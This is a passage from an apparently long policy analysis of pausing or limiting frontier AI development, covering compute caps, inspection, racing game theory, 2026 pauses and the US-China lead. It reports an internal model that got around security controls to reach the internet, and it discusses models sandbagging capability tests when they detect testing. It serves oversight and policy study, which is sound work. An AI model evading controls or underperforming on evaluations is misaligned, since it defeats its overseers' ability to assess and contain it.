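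The Scientist AI is a partial exception. LawZero needs its guardrail to be at least as smart as the agents it monitors, so if a limit held those agents at today's level, the guardrail wouldn't need to exceed that level. Altman and Brockman's emphasis on monitoring could also favour LawZero's design, if the system's written explanations really account for its answers. The same emphasis would count against an ordinary predictor that does more of its reasoning inside the network.

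A test on computer code is irrelevant to weather models and AlphaFold. It would also miss a biological design tool, which might be dangerous even if it could not predict code. Thresholds for particular fields, such as the biology and cybersecurity tests Amodei wants, could cover such a tool, but the law he proposes would apply only to frontier companies and might not reach a small laboratory that built one.

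A compute cap has to specify whether a model's earlier training counts when someone trains it further. Mantic's forecaster started from gpt-oss-120b, whose original training already exceeded MIRI's upper limit. If the rule counted all of a model's training, nobody could train gpt-oss-120b further, even to make it a better forecaster. Developers could keep improving old models in separate runs, each below the limit, if the rule counted only new training.

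Developers could also avoid the waiting period by making a series of small updates. Ten updates that each improved a model by 5% would together improve it by 63%, though no single update would produce a much more capable model. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that went through the full waiting period.

A developer would get credit for building a predictor instead of an agent only if the limit were on assessed risk. Lifland and colleagues expect such a limit to encourage companies to agree on safer algorithms, even ones that were ten times less efficient. Assessors would still need evidence that the predictor was safer, which LawZero's safety bound can't yet provide. They would also have to allow for the chance of theft.

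### Evidence inspectors would need

Inspectors could check the number of chips more easily than anything else, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips and only a few companies can make them. Under MIRI's draft, intelligence agencies and police would use supply records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers to locate existing chips. The coalition would track new chips as companies produced them and ban groups of more than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored sites.

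At 40% of their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the threshold for approval and five years to reach the prohibited level. If the coalition kept lowering the prohibited level to match better algorithms, those five years would shrink to about 200 days after two years of threefold annual gains, or about 50 days after two years of sixfold annual gains. The coalition would then also have to ban smaller groups of chips, and it would have many more of them to find.

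At monitored sites, inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from running an old one. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because much of the computing goes into having the model attempt tasks, which resembles ordinary use. MIRI's researchers would start with inspectors who have continuous physical access to the chips, while the coalition develops tamper-resistant controls in the hardware. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, lists further capacities a halt might require, including chips that can run models but not train them and a way to verify that a chip factory has shut down.

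A ban on research into algorithms would be much harder to check. A few people might find an improvement and test it on a small number of chips, and publications would no longer reveal their findings. The draft relies on several kinds of verification for this, but counting chips cannot rule out that someone has found a better algorithm.

To check prediction loss, inspectors would need the pretrained model, a test text its developer has never seen, and a common way to compare tokens. Developers normally want a low loss, but under Pachocki's limit they would want it to look high. Multiplying every reported probability for the correct token by 0.93 would raise the loss from 0.69 to about 0.76, so inspectors couldn't rely on the company's own figures or outputs. They would have to run the model themselves and confirm that it was the same one the company used. A developer might also leave out training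 text that resembled the test, so that the model did badly on the test but well on everything else. Several secret tests on different subjects would make this harder.

To check what a model is capable of, inspectors have to get it to perform as well as it can. A model that is holding back is harder to notice if it can tell it is being tested and if less of its reasoning is visible. Inspectors could therefore show more convincingly that a model had passed a capability threshold than that it had stayed below one.

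To check a waiting period, inspectors would need records of which models staff used and for what. Amodei exempts safety work, but research into how a model reasons could help developers both control it and improve its successor. Lifland and colleagues avoid the same difficulty in their compute shares by letting companies count work as safety research only if they publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. Companies would then have little reason to label capabilities research as safety work. But requiring publication could be a bad rule for a very strong predictor if it gave outsiders what they needed to build an agent.

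Amodei proposes that evaluators work inside the companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that the evaluators would examine both a company's finished models and how it trains them, and check whether it follows the practices it claims to follow. But thezvi reports that companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators may also see detailed evidence that the public does not, as with METR's findings at Anthropic.

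How soon a limit could start depends on what it restricts. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could make American companies slow down today with almost no preparation. Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that their preferred approach will be impossible without preparation now. They want to restrict only the riskiest automated research, and only after it passes a threshold, so officials must first be able to measure that research and tell it apart from the rest. A complete pause on frontier training needs far less judgement, since an auditor with access to a company's data centres can look for any large training run. An auditor employed by one state is of little use to a rival that doesn't trust that state, so Fist and colleagues also want the United States to speed up work on verification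 technology that both sides could rely on.

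## Whether developers and states would hold back

Inspectors can check compliance with a limit only after a developer or government has agreed to it. Before agreeing, each has to consider what it would lose if a rival built a stronger model while it waited, and how dangerous that model would be for everyone.

### When waiting is the better choice

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to build a successor model or wait. In this invented example, the future is worth 100 to each of them if neither gets ahead. A rival who builds alone gains 20, and the one left behind loses 40. Each successor has an independent risk *r* of causing a catastrophe that leaves both rivals with nothing. If *r* is 5%, a rival who builds alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 120, or 114. The table gives A's expected payoff first and B's second.

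| Risk of 5% | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 100, 100 | 57, 114 |
| **A builds** | 114, 57 | 90, 90 |

A does better by building, whether B waits (114 rather than 100) or builds (90 rather than 57). The same is true for B, so both build and get 90, although each would have got 100 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The incentives change if each successor has a 25% risk of causing the catastrophe:

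| Risk of 25% | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 100, 100 | 45, 90 |
| **A builds** | 90, 45 | 56, 56 |

A now prefers to wait if B waits, but still prefers to build if B builds. This is an assurance game, in which the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

With these payoffs, the dilemma becomes an assurance game when *r* passes 1/6, because building alone is worth less than 100. When *r* is above 40%, A does better by waiting even if B builds, because 60(1 − *r*) is more than 100(1 − *r*)².

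Restraint depends on how large each side believes the risk to be. If A puts it at 25% and B at 5%, B will build regardless, and A, expecting this, will build too. One rival who thinks the danger is small can therefore lead others to build despite their greater fears.

Whether A should wait also depends on how bad it believes losing the race would be. At a risk of 25%, A should wait only if it is at least 53% sure that B will wait. If the loss from falling behind were 80 instead of 40, A would have to be about 80% sure.

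Verification can provide that confidence in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, A has no reason to wait even if it knows that B is waiting, because A could still get 114 by building. Verification helps in that case only if it leads to a response. If B discovers A's project early enough to start its own, A gets 90 instead of 114. At a risk of 5%, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of such early discovery is above about 59%. A legal penalty worth more than 14 would also remove the incentive to cheat, even without a response from B.

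### Statements and agreements

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

In July, 1,171 employees of the companies that make the most capable models signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientist of Meta AI. The letter says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately limiting the speed of automated AI development.

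Signing the letter did not commit anyone to slow down. It may still have been useful in an assurance game, because each company learned that senior people at its rivals also took the danger seriously. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing, writing that the letter helped establish common knowledge that companies might need ways to coordinate.

According to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories. Amodei then proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026): outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He committed Anthropic only to the first. He noted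 that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and would need the government's support.

Amodei also addressed the objection that developers who slowed down would not know what to do with the extra time. He thought this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

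President Trump rejected the idea within days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his view that whoever wins with AI wins. If he means that second place is worth very little, waiting without assurance that rivals will also wait looks reckless. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option, and that Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy of containment. The United States and China could thus each see the other's call for restraint as an attempt to win.

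At the end of September, six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his outside evaluators. These measures could make a later limit easier to verify, but none would itself delay a successor model.

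The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which differ little except in what they call the technology. The channel could help if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's infrastructure and the victim suspected a deliberate attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an incident and who would answer on each side. Neither government would learn from the channel whether the other was training a stronger model.

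Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Trump said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he ruled out any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes these remarks and Bessent's view that the United States "must stay ahead". The two governments seem willing to limit some uses of AI while still competing over its capability. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

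OpenAI and Anthropic's 30 November proposals differ over who should set the rules. OpenAI wants the laboratories to agree on limits, and says it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal does not say who would check compliance with the agreement or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement without checks and penalties leaves every payoff unchanged. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a law, because a single company that ignored voluntary rules could endanger the public.

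Congress may be more receptive to safety legislation than it was in September. The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made such legislation more likely.

### Pauses and delays

Some developers have also delayed work or given up products. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause in August on reinforcement learning intended for deployment. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra*. GPT-6 Astra began to reach customers a few days later.

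Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI again stopped training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI says that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that a laboratory that slows down alone cannot know whether the others are doing the same. In an assurance game, players hold back when they are confident that the others will too, and OpenAI paused without that confidence.

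On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by the company's researchers, including about unauthorised behaviour. This is the only known case in 2026 of a leading developer shelving a nearly finished flagship model over safety concerns. But the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November with alignment results mostly similar to GPT-6 Astra's, so the delay did not clearly produce a safer model.

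On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

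If the whole delay carries through to the finished model, then at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the longest task Anthropic's best model can handle at any given date will be about 23% shorter than it would have been:

2^(−1.4/3.6) ≈ 0.77

The real effect should be smaller. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research at Anthropic has continued and will make up part of the lost time. The company's current models also remain available.

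Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that, besides delaying pretraining, the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety projects. Dozens of others had already moved. Anthropic has also begun training sensitive models on isolated computers and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. Amodei will extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress in January, but according to Diario TI he presents all these measures as experiments and does not promise to keep them.

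Investors did not obviously punish the decision. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its share price rose by more than 10% on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, because the shares were recovering from a fall the week before and Reuters had reported that Anthropic was about to make an announcement about encryption.

As of 3 December, no rival appears to have matched Anthropic's delay. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, which is hostile to Amodei's proposals. thezvi points out that OpenAI's graph of prediction loss includes an internal model that improves on GPT-6.2.

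### Whether China would take the lead

Amodei's first reason for opposing a full pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, examined how Chinese AI would fare if American developers slowed down and China did not agree to do the same. It estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if their developers could not follow American work.

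The first figure comes mainly from Epoch AI, which compared the release dates of models with similar capabilities and found an average gap of seven months. Release dates may understate the American lead, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk's author would add about two months to the gap to account for this.

The second figure comes from the Institute for Progress. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. That advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past. The institute estimates that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 months of it through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap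 Epoch observed. That agreement is reassuring, although there is little evidence on how much distillation helps.

ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following American developers is larger still. Chinese developers can buy training data and practice tasks months later for much less money, copy methods that Americans have already tested, and hear about new ideas. Some may also steal secrets. If American laboratories kept new models to themselves for another six months, Chinese developers would have six months less of recent work to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. But delaying release alone wouldn't slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies.

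Restrictions on computing power would cost the United States part of its lead, though ChinaTalk thinks probably not all of it. We can get a rough idea from the institute's figures. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the advantage in computing power is worth about 3.25 months. Suppose that Chinese laboratories kept all their computing power and still recovered half the lead by copying:

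| Share of development compute American laboratories keep | Advantage over China | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |
| A tenth | 1.6 times | 2.2 months | 1.1 months |

These leads would take time to emerge, since a restriction would not make existing models worse. Halving development would leave most of America's lead intact, but Lifland and colleagues' compute shares could cut development to a tenth, which would leave very little. Whether America can safely slow down on its own therefore depends on how far it slows.

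One counterargument is that Chinese laboratories use computing power more efficiently. ChinaTalk, following Epoch's Anson Ho, answers that laboratories with less computing power can run fewer experiments, so there is little reason to expect them to find better algorithms faster. Chinese researchers have made important improvements in efficiency, but American developers can adopt those too.

American companies are also making distillation harder, which would weaken the idea that Chinese progress slows when American progress does. Anthropic says, based on early evidence, that hiding its models' full reasoning and blocking suspicious requests has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If this lasts, China will fall further behind but depend less on American progress. The United States would then start a pause with a larger lead, but the pause would slow China less.

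ChinaTalk doubts that the barriers will hold everywhere. Resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. In programming, a model's edits and commands remain visible even if its reasoning is hidden, and a developer can test whether the resulting code works. Chinese models also seem closest to American ones in programming, which matters most for automating AI research. An average lead of seven months across many abilities could therefore be shorter in programming, the area that worries people most.

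Even so, Anthropic's six-week delay is only about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and the United States would lose the full six weeks only if every leading American company waited and Chinese progress did not slow at all. A delay of a few months therefore does not require China's participation. A halt lasting many years would outlast any lead of this size, so MIRI's draft treaty has to include China.

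### What developers have given up so far

These pauses can be read as a hopeful sign. Developers accepted real disadvantages although no law or agreement required it, and in Anthropic's case no incident had prompted it. Anthropic paused soon after its shares went on sale, when a company might be especially reluctant to slow down. If developers were in a strict prisoner's dilemma with high stakes, we would expect no such delays.

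But a short delay has much lower stakes than giving up a successor. In the example, a developer should wait even while its rival builds if the risk it avoids, as a percentage, is greater than its loss from falling behind. A developer that gives up a successor loses 40, so the risk has to exceed 40%. If it loses 4 from a six-week delay, avoiding a risk of just over 4% is enough. Anthropic would also get some of the benefit itself, because better security protects its models from theft. A company could sensibly delay for six weeks but never agree to give up the next generation.

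The second reading fits the record better. Every pause by OpenAI followed misconduct by its models or concern about it, and every one involved the company's own safeguards. Each time, a more capable model still appeared within about two months. Anthropic's delay is the best evidence for the hopeful reading because it was preventive, but it is still meant to prepare for training the next model.

It is also unclear whether the leading companies want a longer halt even if everyone joins. Amodei gives two further reasons against a pause, that AI has great benefits and that developers can build it safely, and both would still apply if rivals stopped. If this were an assurance game, he would prefer waiting together to building alone. Thezvi wants him to say whether a universal, indefinite pause would be desirable. Thezvi also criticises him for promising to stop if safe development proved impossible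 but not explaining how he would find that out.

No leading developer appears to have chosen predictors or specialised systems over a successor to its general-purpose model. OpenAI replaced GPT-6.1 Astra with another general-purpose model, and Anthropic has moved employees to work on making such models safer. LawZero has chosen to build a predictor first, but it had no competing agent to give up. Hudson feared that a leading developer would turn its best predictor into an agent, and all the companies that paused in 2026 have continued to do so.
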